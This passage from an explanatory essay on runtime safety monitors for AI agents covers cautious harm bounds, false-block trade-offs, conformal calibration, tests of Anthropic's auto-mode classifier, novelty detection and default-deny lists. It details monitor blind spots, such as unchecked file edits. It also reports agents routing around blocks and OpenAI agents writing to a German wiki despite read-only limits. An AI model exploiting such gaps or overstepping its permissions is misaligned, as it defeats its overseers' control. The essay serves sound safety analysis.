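The weighted average is 4%, so a monitor with a limit of 10% would allow the backup, even though the estimate from a theory with a weight of 0.08 is 50%. Bengio and colleagues instead take the highest estimate among the theories that are still credible. They rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. With α = 0.05, the second theory stays in, since 0.08 is about 8% of 0.98, and the third drops out at 2%. The bound on harm is then 50%, so the monitor blocks the backup.

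They prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the credible set at every step, however long the run. When it is, the bound can't be lower than the real probability of harm. The proof doesn't assume that the data are independent samples from an unchanging source. The paper's simpler version does, and an acting agent would usually violate that assumption.

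The guarantee requires a very cautious monitor. If the true theory had a prior weight of 10% and the designers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.005. The third theory then also counts as credible, and the monitor blocks "delete logs" in every state, so the disk eventually fills. Even at α = 0.05, the monitor blocks all three actions at (2, uncopied), because continuing carries the same 50% risk and deleting would certainly lose the records.

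The same problem appeared in a small simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With a very small α, the monitor blocked almost everything, and the agent earned little reward. With α near 1, the monitor rarely blocked anything, and the agent often triggered an explosion. At intermediate values, the monitor did about as well as one using the plain average. The simulation had 1,024 equally likely theories, so 95% confidence requires an α of about 0.00005, which is well within the range where the monitor blocks almost everything.

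Even a monitor that knew the true theory often let the agent die when the limit was a 10% risk per action. Taking a 10% risk 25 times in a row is fatal 93% of the time. Probabilistic shields also have difficulty with risks that accumulate.

No one has yet built such a monitor for an agent with real tools. The open problems Bengio and colleagues list include limiting overcaution, computing the posterior, and turning a plain-language description of harm into a probability. A practical version would approximate the posterior with a neural network, and the proof doesn't cover the network's errors.

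### Misses and false blocks

All three designs produce an estimate, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the monitor blocks the action. Consider an agent that makes 10,000 calls, of which 20 are dangerous. A monitor that misses 11% of dangerous calls and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones will catch about 18 of the 20, miss about 2, and block about 40 harmless calls. (Both rates come from Anthropic, but from different tests.)

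Harmless calls are so much more common than dangerous ones that more than two-thirds of the 58 blocks are mistakes, even though the false-block rate is low. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that users frustrated by repeated false denials may switch a guardrail off or grant broader permissions. The monitor can also miss dangerous calls. If the misses are independent of one another, the chance of catching all 20 dangerous calls is 0.89²⁰, or about 10%.

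Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more dangerous calls but also blocks more harmless ones. In principle, a monitor should block an action when p × L > (1 − p) × c, where p is the probability of harm, L is the loss from allowing a harmful action and c is the loss from blocking a harmless one. If L is a thousand times c, the monitor should block when p exceeds about 0.1%. Few monitors can distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, so in practice designers tend to adjust the threshold until the number of false blocks is tolerable.

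Ray describes the best available trade-off between missing dangerous actions and blocking harmless ones. Each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate, and these pairs form a frontier. By a classical result in statistics, a monitor reaches the frontier if it ranks actions by how many times more probable its information would be if the action were dangerous than if it were harmless. A monitor with the same information cannot do better, even if it combines several models.

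Suppose deleting a server's logs is dangerous only when no copy exists, and a monitor receives the command "delete logs" but no information about copies. It can't distinguish dangerous deletions from harmless ones, so it can only block all of them, none of them, or some at random. If it blocks half at random, it will on average miss half of the dangerous deletions and block half of the harmless ones. Better reasoning won't help, but checking whether a copy exists would let the monitor distinguish them every time.

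Anthropic's experience partly fits this. The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode on synthetic dangerous cases, and Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment. Its miss rate across all the cases fell from 12% to 7%. Yet in the earlier test, adding the agent's explanations and tool output made the classifier worse. This shows that extra information can make a real model perform worse, even when an ideal model would use or ignore it.

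Adding auto mode's second stage also reduces false blocks but lets more dangerous calls through. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of real dangerous ones. With both stages, those rates were 0.4% and 17%. In the example above, the first stage alone would have blocked about 850 harmless calls instead of 40.

These rates come from recorded proposals, and Ray points out that a monitor changes what an agent proposes next. If the monitor blocks a deletion, the agent may back up the logs and propose the deletion again, now that it is harmless, or it may look for another command that frees the space. Recordings made without the monitor contain neither response, so in general they can't show how often a monitored agent will cause harm.

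### Conformal calibration

Designers can use conformal calibration to limit the miss rate without assuming that the monitor's risk scores are accurate. They collect n dangerous actions, run the monitor on each and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To keep the miss rate at or below β, they calculate k = β(n + 1), rounded down, and set the threshold at the k-th lowest score. The monitor blocks any action that scores at or above the threshold.

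This works because a new dangerous action is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The monitor misses it only if its score is below the k-th lowest of the old scores, which happens with probability at most k/(n + 1). With 52 examples and a target of 5%, k is 2, and the miss rate is at most 2/53, or 3.8%. With a target of 1%, k is 0, so there are too few examples to set a threshold and the monitor has to block everything. A 1% target needs at least 99 examples.

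A poor monitor can satisfy the same guarantee as a good one. If its scores are almost random, the threshold will be so low that the monitor blocks nearly all harmless actions too. Ray notes that the guarantee may hold only because the monitor blocks everything. The guarantee also averages over all kinds of dangerous actions, so a monitor that meets a 5% limit on missed dangerous actions could miss every example of a rare kind.

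The key assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the dangerous actions in use together with the calibration examples would not change the probabilities. A new tool, a new version of the agent or a change in its surroundings can break this assumption. The monitor itself can also break it by changing what the agent proposes. The assumption is hardest to defend in unforeseen states, because the designers had no examples from them.

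### What the tests of auto mode found

Anthropic's best-known figures come from a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected an agent's commands during coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers stopped it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

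The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 943 together, only 6 more than the classifier alone. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

This is good evidence that people who click through dozens of prompts make poor monitors. But the testers weren't protecting their own work, and someone looking after a live database might pay more attention. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The published account of the study gives no false-block rate for either the testers or the classifier.

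Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to rate the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The 17% miss rate comes from an earlier test on 52 real actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

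Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this kind of judgment independently of Anthropic. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each request determined which items the agent could touch, and there were similar items nearby that it had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel a job for ticket 4812 when there was also one for ticket 4819.

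The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected an item outside the request. Auto mode let 115 of these (81.0%) through. It also blocked 22 of the 111 harmless actions. Another Claude model judged which actions were dangerous, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

In 51 of the 115 misses, the classifier never received the action. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored items, and auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder. That count depends partly on how the researchers built the test, since on many real systems editing a project file wouldn't cancel anybody's job. But the exemption exists outside the test. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which used version 2.1.288, reports that file operations already allowed in the working folder still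 skip the classifier.

The classifier allowed 64 of the 91 dangerous actions even when it did receive them. Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block include cancelling a job that the agent only guessed was the user's, but in this test auto mode allowed 17 of 32 dangerous job cancellations.

| Test | Run by | Dangerous actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands | Anthropic | 1,053 | 11% | not reported |
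| Real cases from employees | Anthropic | 52 | 17% | 0.4% (of 10,000 separate calls) |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions | Ji and colleagues | 142 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ambiguous tasks, classifier only | Ji and colleagues | 91 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Most of the difference between these figures probably comes from the choice of cases. The commands in the tester study were obviously dangerous, whereas in the stress test the same command could be right for one job and wrong for another. For this reason, Ji and colleagues say that their rates are not directly comparable with the 17%. The classifier's limited input may also have contributed, because Anthropic removes tool output from it, including any list showing who owns each job.

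The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Tasks that involved deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without those tasks the rate would be 64%. The stress test also predates the changes Anthropic announced in August 2026, so the current classifier might do better.

Even so, the stress test is the more relevant warning for agents that run servers. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%. It missed 74.7% of dangerous actions on production systems and other shared resources, compared with 88.1% on low-impact ones, but it also blocked 34.8% of harmless actions, compared with 9.2%. The classifier was more cautious where more was at stake, but not much better at distinguishing dangerous actions from harmless ones.

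### Estimates far from the data

A monitor's confidence is a poor guide to whether its training prepared it for a case. *Parallax* (2026) describes a classifier trained to recognise malicious instructions in text, which its developers then applied to an agent's actions. In the strictest configuration, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions, and this classifier caused 14 of those blocks. It labelled ordinary file operations, emails and web requests as attacks with a confidence of 1.00. These mistakes were cautious, but a classifier working far from its training data could also label dangerous actions as safe.

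ProbGuard's estimates fail differently, because they don't show how much data they are based on. Suppose past runs left (2, uncopied) only twice, with a backup each time. The formula then gives 3/5 for a backup and 1/5 each for continuing and for failure. Three-fifths of the total probability comes from the 1s added to the counts, not from the observed runs. A reader who sees only the estimates can't distinguish them from ones based on thousands of runs.

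A general language model has a better chance than the other schemes of judging the risk of an unfamiliar tool, since it can draw on text about similar ones. This is why the classifier can assess compressing logs sensibly. But no one can list the situations the model's training covered, so a designer can't easily tell when it meets one outside them. The error rates that companies publish describe only the cases in their tests.

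Only the cautious bound is designed to rise when evidence is thin. With few observations, many theories remain credible, and the most pessimistic one sets the estimate. As data accumulate, theories that predict badly drop out and the monitor can allow more. But the bound covers only dangers that appear in at least one of the theories. If none of the server's three theories includes a second program that starts next week, the monitor can assign the first theory a probability near 1 and still misestimate the risk of the next backup. Engineers therefore need a separate test of whether the current state resembles anything in the data, mainly for the other designs but to some extent for this one too.

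## Recognising that the agent has left the analysed states

The monitors described so far check whether an action is dangerous, which is a different question from whether anyone's analysis covers the current state. For example, when the server has 1 unit free and uncopied logs, every action fails, even though its designers analysed that state completely. With a larger disk and 4 units free, the server is outside the analysis, but "continue" is harmless.

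Engineers need to know whether the agent is still in the states they analysed, because their judgements about what is dangerous may not hold outside those states. For example, a shield that blocks unsafe actions can guarantee safety only while its model matches the environment.

For the six-state server, part of the check is a lookup, since a missing row means that nobody analysed the state. The lookup doesn't work when a reading has a row but the row is wrong, or when there are too many possible readings to list. In those cases, engineers compare either each step with the transition model or current data with past data.

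### Comparing steps with the transition model

A safety proof applies only to systems that behave like the model in the proof. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) illustrates this with a proof about a bouncing ball, which would not make any car safer if an engineer renamed the file "car".

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a way to check during a run whether the real system still fits the model. Their main example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller chooses a net inflow f of between −1 and 1 litre per second, and chooses again after at most ε seconds. If the tank holds x litres and its maximum is m, the inflow must not exceed (m − x)/ε. According to the model, the tank holds x + ft litres after t seconds. The monitor therefore takes the old level x and the new level x⁺ and checks that

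−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + ft, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

Suppose a 100-litre tank holds 98 litres and the controller sets the inflow at least once every 4 seconds. The largest safe inflow is 0.5 litres per second, which should bring the level to 99 litres after 2 seconds. If the gauge reads 99.5 at that point, the model is wrong about something, even though the tank has not overflowed. In practice the monitor has to tolerate small differences, because the real water level never matches the equation exactly.

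A theorem prover derives the formula from the model. It also proves that whenever the formula holds, the model could have produced the observed step, so the original safety proof still covers the run. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) evaluated monitors of this kind on ordinary robot hardware.

Suppose a second program starts writing to the server's disk, and the agent continues with 3 units free and uncopied logs. The table predicts that 2 units will remain, but the disk shows 1. The mismatch immediately shows that the model is wrong, but the server is already in its dead end. If the agent had backed up instead, the same mismatch would have left 1 unit free and copied logs, which the agent could still have deleted. In both cases the agent sees the mismatch only after the step, so detecting it helps only if the agent can still recover from the resulting state.

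Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, formalise the difference between a bad control choice and a wrong model. If the controller chooses a bad action, a monitor can discard it before it takes effect, and they prove that a suitable fallback then keeps the system safe. If the model is wrong, the monitor detects the error from physical effects that nobody can undo. In that case, their theorem guarantees recovery only if the fallback takes over from the state where the violation began.

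ModelPlex also includes a prediction monitor, which checks an action in advance against every outcome within a stated distance of the forecast. If the designers allow for steps that use 2 units, this monitor rejects "continue" when 3 units are free and the logs have not been copied, as the more cautious shield did. But someone has to set that distance, and Mitsch and Platzer say that no safety guarantee is possible if the real system could be arbitrarily far from the model.

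### Measuring distance from past data

A novelty detector, also known as an out-of-distribution detector, needs no transition model. It measures how far the present input lies from past data and raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold. One common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x is the list of current readings and μ is the list of their past averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and which readings tend to rise and fall together. With a single reading, D is the number of standard deviations between that reading and its average.

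Suppose a monitor records how many requests a database receives each hour and how much it writes to disk. Requests cause writing, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. In a busy hour, both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is 2.4. In another hour, writing is 1.5 standard deviations above average but requests are 1.5 below, and D² is 45. D² is much higher in the second hour because heavy writing with few requests is unusual, even though neither reading is unusual by itself.

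The engineers can set the threshold by applying conformal calibration to ordinary hours, which limits false alarms, rather than to dangerous actions, which limits misses. If they score 999 ordinary hours and raise an alarm for any score above the tenth-highest, say 9.2, another ordinary hour has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, which works out to about one every four days. The hour of unexplained writing would set off this alarm, but the busy hour would not.

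Limiting the misses as well would require a representative sample of unforeseen states. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) argues that no such sample exists, so nobody can justify an absolute detection rate for an advanced detector of this type.

A cruder check may make it possible to estimate the share of out-of-scope uses that are detected. In the paper's example, a component is meant for cars in Germany, and half of all uses outside its intended scope occur abroad. A location check that catches 99% of the uses abroad therefore catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. The example assumes the figure of one half, which in a real case would come partly from expert opinion.

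### What each detector can find

The two approaches miss different unforeseen states. The table compares them on each way a state can be unforeseen, and it splits missing facts by whether they affect any reading.

| Unforeseen state on the server | Comparison with the model | Novelty detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model: every backup uses two units | alarm after the first backup | no alarm if past backups did the same |
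| Unexamined combination: 1 unit free and uncopied logs | no alarm, since every action has its predicted result | alarm only if the combination is rare in past data |
| Missing fact, visible effect: a second program writes to the disk | alarm after the first affected step | alarm if the pattern of readings is unusual |
| Missing fact, no visible effect: the copies are on the same disk | no alarm | no alarm |

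A novelty detector learns what is normal only from its data. If the server has always used two units per backup, the detector will treat that as normal, even if the designers' table lists a different figure. It may also treat a combination as normal when the designers never examined it. Waymo's cars met school buses regularly, so a detector that scored camera images would probably have raised no alarm there.

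The last row is the hard case. Suppose two servers both show 2 units free and copied logs, but one keeps its copies elsewhere and the other keeps them on the disk that "delete logs" clears. Any score computed from these readings is the same for both. Deleting the logs on the second server destroys the records, but free space still returns to 3 and an uncopied batch begins, as the table predicts, so the loss produces no mismatch.

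Mitsch and Platzer deal with a milder version of this problem, in which a monitor can't measure the quantities that determine whether the model is accurate. When a wheel slips, for instance, its actual effect differs from the commanded one. Their monitor infers such differences from how other quantities change over time. But on the server, nothing else changes until somebody needs the copies, so the monitor needs a new observation, such as a regular attempt to restore the logs from a copy stored off the disk. This test could reveal several kinds of fault that nobody had listed, but someone still has to think of testing the copies.

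### Limits on learning to detect the unfamiliar

A better learning algorithm can't remove this difficulty. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when an algorithm that sees only ordinary examples can learn to detect unfamiliar ones, and they extended their answers in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that any classifier in its family could achieve as the number of examples grows. The algorithm must do this for every combination of ordinary and unfamiliar data under consideration.

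If all combinations are allowed, detection is provably not learnable for any family containing at least two classifiers that disagree about what to accept, because the two sources can overlap, so the same input can come from either.

Suppose the reading "2 units free, copied logs" makes up 10% of ordinary readings, and servers with their copies on the wrong disk always give that reading. A detector that accepts it misses every such server, while one that rejects it raises a false alarm on 10% of ordinary readings. If 1% of all readings come from the faulty servers, accepting gives an error rate of 1% and rejecting gives 9.9%. If half do, accepting gives 50% and rejecting gives 5%. The training data contain only ordinary readings, so they can't show how many readings will come from faulty servers. No algorithm can make the right choice in both situations from such data, however much of it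 there is.

Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of classifiers with limited flexibility (finite VC dimension) that can reject any given input but may accept infinitely many. The unfamiliar inputs could lie anywhere the training data don't reach, and a limited family can't draw the boundary everywhere it might be needed. For standard fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

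These are worst-case results, and the same paper describes when detection can succeed. If only finitely many distributions of ordinary data are possible and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition requires that, for each ordinary distribution, one classifier is nearly the best available both on the ordinary data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany them. Images that differ clearly from the training images in content and style can satisfy this condition. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector, and that different settings need different algorithms.

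*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) attributes part of the pessimism to how learnability is defined. Several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability. But the paper also shows that detection can fail even by this standard, including when ordinary and unfamiliar data never overlap. The practical lesson for engineers is to specify which kinds of unfamiliar state a detector should find and to test it on those.

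### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect novelty detector would not catch every mistake. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, using 54 scenarios that paired two image classifiers with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. The sets contained new kinds of object, images with changes such as blur or brightness, or images altered to mislead the classifier. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector and count how many of the classifier's mistakes it caught.

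With new kinds of object, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the mistakes in the median scenario. It did worse on the other types of novelty. It also rejected many correct answers, because a classifier can classify some unfamiliar images correctly. One classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary images and still right on 80.4% after a moderate change in brightness. Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge monitors by the errors they catch. When they ranked six monitors this way, the order differed from the ranking by how well the monitors detected novelty.

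The 93% figure depends on the mix of images. A novelty detector can't catch mistakes on familiar images, so it scores worse on tests that contain more of these mistakes. With equal numbers of familiar and new images, a 7.5% error rate on the familiar ones is enough to produce a figure of 93%. The distinction between novelty and error doesn't depend on the mix. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, adopts this distinction, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) repeats that novelty is at best a rough proxy for error.

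*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes that a monitor also check the model's internal features. The monitor discards an answer if the features that should support it are missing, even if the image of the runway looks valid and the model is confident. This check addresses cases where a system fails to recognise a state that its designers did analyse, which may have happened with Waymo's cars in the construction zones.

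Guérin and colleagues are right about the danger of an action, but their argument is weaker on coverage. Nobody had grounds to rely on an answer in an unanalysed state, even if it was correct. Judging a monitor by its errors also requires test cases with known right answers, which designers don't have for situations they never thought of. Designers have reason to measure both danger and coverage. An unfamiliar state is a reason to trust the other monitors less, but it is not by itself evidence that the next action will do harm.

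### Tests on robots

Most recent tests of such detectors on systems that act involve robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks with about 80 runs of each policy. One of its detectors measures the Mahalanobis distance between the features in the model's last layer and those from its training data.

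The other detector measures how consistent the robot's successive plans are. The robot plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first part and then plans again. If new plans keep contradicting the unused part of the previous one, the detector raises an alarm. Neither detector needs examples of failure. The combined system, VLA-FAIL, warns when either detector's score passes its threshold.

The researchers measured how well the scores picked out failed runs, using the area under the precision-recall curve. The area is 1 if some threshold catches every failure without a false alarm.

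| Task and model | Distance | Consistency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Results for different tasks aren't directly comparable, because a random score does better where failures are more common. Detectors can be compared within a task, but the better one varies from task to task, and combining them can be worse than using the right one alone. The figures also measure how well the detectors identify failures, not whether a state was among those analysed. Seligmann and colleagues say that novelty is not enough to predict failure, since a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene or fail in one that looks normal.

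Consistency checks miss a robot that is standing still, because its behaviour is consistent. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), therefore also uses a vision-language model to check video of the task for signs of progress. Like VLA-FAIL, Sentinel needs no examples of failure.

*SAFE* (2025) instead trains a detector on runs labelled as successes or failures and tests it on new tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) finds that detectors calibrated only on familiar runs can warn late or not at all when the scene or the wording of the instruction changes. It therefore trains on deliberately varied scenes and instructions, which made detection more reliable under such changes.

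*VLA-Scope* (2026) separates the two questions most clearly, with one component that detects changed inputs and another that predicts failure. However, the first component learns from labelled examples of seven kinds of disturbance that the researchers chose in advance, so success on those would show only that it recognises foreseen changes.

### Language models and software agents

There is little evidence on software agents. Much of the work on language models tests detection on single texts. *AP-OOD* (2026), for example, improves novelty detection for summarising and translating, where a novel input might be a recipe instead of a news article.

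*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) gives a reason not to assume that these methods will carry over to agents. One distance-based score separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 0.919. AUROC is the chance that a random unusual text scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing. But the spam and normal messages differed in length, and the AUROC fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared texts of similar length.

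In another test, on hate speech, a different distance score tended to rate the unusual texts as closer to normal than the normal ones. Its AUROC was 0.444, while a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features. The centre of the unusual texts was further away, but the texts were packed more tightly around it. For example, if normal readings are −3, −2, 2 and 3, their average is 0. If every unusual reading is 1, the unusual group is easy to identify, yet each of its readings is closer to that average than any normal reading. On a server, an agent stuck in a loop could produce similarly uniform readings and look more normal than it usually does.

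Saghir is an independent researcher who worked alone and mainly with a small model, and the reversal didn't appear everywhere. In ten further evaluations, performance was better than chance in five and inconclusive in the other five. Still, the results show that a detector's designers have to test the score they will use and check that it isn't just measuring length.

*TrajAD* (2026) comes closer to agents at work by training a model to find errors in records of agents' runs. One version was trained on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks, then tested on embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated space. It scored 83.09% on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, compared with 83.84% for a version also trained on embodied tasks. But it identified the exact error in only 38.25% of cases. The F1 scores are encouraging evidence that error detection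 can transfer to a new domain, but the experiment doesn't test whether a monitor can recognise that the domain is new.

Published tests of that ability in agents using live tools are hard to find. Checking steps against a transition model may be easier for some software agents than for robots, because many tools return exact results. A monitor for the server could read the free space after every call and compare it with the table. A general-purpose agent with a shell usually has no such table, which also makes shields hard to build for it.

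## Can a fixed set of safe actions cover every state an agent reaches?

A monitor that recognises an unfamiliar state still has to allow something there. If designers could list actions that are safe in every state the agent might reach, recognising the state would hardly matter. But three premises together imply that no such list exists for most deployed agents:

- Whether an action is safe depends on the state in which the agent takes it.
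- Designers know that an action is safe only in states they have analysed.
- A deployed agent reaches states that its designers have not analysed.

If all three are true, the agent will reach some state where no listed action is known to be safe. The server with a larger disk and 4 units free is one such state, since "continue" is harmless there but nobody has checked. The conclusion is about what designers know, so a listed action may still turn out to be safe. A single unanalysed state is enough to make the conclusion true, so a designer would want to know how often agents reach such states before giving up on lists.

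### How many states there are, and how many are new

Forty yes-or-no facts give 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible states. A computer with a correct transition model can check them all. The cluster that checked the ACAS X table compared 648 billion combinations in about eight days, and at that rate a trillion would take about two weeks. But each additional fact doubles the work, so with sixty facts the same cluster would need about 39,000 years.

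An agent visits only a small part of such a space. At one step per second, it takes 31.5 million steps in a year, so in that time it can enter at most 0.003% of a trillion states. If the states it enters fall into a modest number of recurring classes, designers can collect these classes from records of past runs. They then need to estimate what the records leave out.

The Good-Turing estimate provides one. It grew out of Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If N is the number of recorded steps and n₁ is the number of classes that occur exactly once among them, then

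chance that a further step falls in an unseen class ≈ n₁ / N.

Suppose an agent's record contains 10,000 steps, and 120 classes of state appear in it exactly once. By this estimate, about 1.2% of further steps will fall in classes not in the record.

To see why, suppose we remove one step at random from the record. Its class is missing from the other 9,999 steps only if it is one of the 120 that occurred once, which has a 1.2% chance. If the order of the steps makes no difference, the next step has about the same chance of belonging to an unseen class. This chance grows over a long run. If steps were independent, a run of 50 would have about a 45% chance (1 − 0.988⁵⁰) of entering at least one unseen class.

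Steps are not independent, because each state follows from the one before, and an agent that enters an unusual state often stays near it. Suppose the 10,000 steps come from 200 runs, and in 60 of those runs the agent spends four steps in a row in a class that no other run contains. The estimate ignores these classes because each occurs four times and so doesn't count towards n₁. Yet about 30% of new runs will probably bring another class of this kind. The estimate can also be too high. A single run on a failing disk might supply all 120 of the classes that occurred once, while the other 199 runs supply none.

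Engineers can avoid part of the problem by leaving out whole runs instead of single steps. The share of runs that contain at least one class found in no other run estimates the chance that the next run will contain a new class. This estimate assumes that runs are independent and that conditions stay the same, so a software update can invalidate it.

Good-Turing counts only differences that the state description records. If the description doesn't record which disk holds a server's copies, a server with its copies on the wrong disk isn't counted as new. A high estimate can therefore show that the third premise is true of a particular agent, but a low estimate can't show that it is false.

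### An action that is safe everywhere

The coverage argument fails if one listed action is safe in every state, because the agent could always take that action and the designers would not have to foresee which states it reaches. The obvious candidates are actions that change nothing, such as reading a gauge.

No such action can exist in a system that has a dead end, and the server has one. Suppose the designers add a fourth action, "check space", which uses no disk space. If nothing else writes to the disk, the agent can repeat this action forever without failing, so the dead end disappears. But if the database keeps writing to the disk whatever the agent does, the disk still fills up and the dead end remains.

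For a fixed action to be safe in every state, it must have the same harmless effect in all of them, and nothing else may cause a failure in the meantime. An agent that answers questions from a read-only copy of an archive meets this condition, because its searches don't change the archive and a late answer harms nobody.

Reading is less reliably harmless on the open web, because whether a web request changes anything depends on the site that receives it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that in May 2026, OpenAI agents were doing timed retrieval tasks in an environment that was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. The agents discovered that they could write to DSEWiki, a German-language programming wiki, and used it as a message board. They kept posting after the wiki's administrator began deleting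 their pages.

### Refusing whatever is not on the list

Default-deny seems to supply the missing action, because the monitor can refuse the agent's proposal in any state. Gaps in the list would then make the agent less useful but no more dangerous. This is right for many of the actions people worry about. If the monitor blocks a payment, the money stays in the account, and a blocked email stays in the drafts folder.

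According to this reply, the list has gaps, but they don't matter. That is true if doing nothing is safe in every state the agent can reach, and if the listed actions are safe in whatever order and state the agent uses them. An agent that drafts refunds for a shop can meet both conditions. Its only listed action is writing a draft, and no money moves until a clerk has read it. If the agent writes no draft, the customer waits a little longer. A car in traffic fails the first condition, because stopping in a lane can cause a collision.

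Designers can easily overlook the requirement about order. Infosecurity Magazine warns that several permitted steps can combine into an outcome nobody intended. For example, the server's permission table lets the agent continue into the dead end. There the monitor blocks every action, and the disk still fills if the database keeps writing.

Refusals also change what the agent tries next. In one study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, agents carried out transactions for simulated customers, and a checker blocked 94% of their unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the verifier tax, and they say the finding needs independent replication because it rests on a single study. A complete default-deny list should close more of those routes than a checker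 that looks for unsafe actions, but that alone would not get the tasks done.

### Grouping endless states into a few classes

Designers do not have to analyse states one at a time. Like the rule about copying logs, an entry in a table can apply to a whole class of states. The permission table had no row for a server with 4 units free. The table below has a row for every disk:

| Class of state | Listed action | State afterwards |
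|---|---|---|
| Copied logs, at least 1 unit free | delete logs | disk cleared, uncopied logs |
| Uncopied logs, at least 2 units free | back up | one unit less, copied logs |
| Uncopied logs, 1 unit free | none | failure, whatever the agent does |

On any disk that holds at least 2 units, the action listed for copied logs leads to uncopied logs with at least 2 units free, and the action listed for that class leads back to copied logs. An agent that starts in either class and follows the table never reaches the last row. The designers can also permit "continue" wherever at least 3 units are free, so that the database can do some work.

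Grouping states into classes works when every state the agent reaches belongs to some class, the monitor can tell which one, and each class has at least one listed action that is safe in all its states. If the safe choice depends on only five of forty yes-or-no facts, the list has to cover only 2⁵ = 32 classes instead of about a trillion states.

But designers can't make the classes as coarse as they like. If they merge the two uncopied classes, no single action is safe in every state of the merged class, because it includes the dead end. A missing fact, such as where the copies are kept, also leaves a class with no action that is safe in all its states, and does so without anyone noticing.

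### Procedures for symptoms after Three Mile Island

In nuclear power plants, a good choice of classes has greatly extended coverage. Until about 1980, emergency procedures at American plants were mostly event-based, meaning that each one dealt with a specific accident, such as a broken coolant pipe. Operators had to diagnose the accident before they could choose a procedure. If they misdiagnosed it, if two things went wrong together, or if the accident wasn't one the procedures covered, the procedures could mislead them or give no help.

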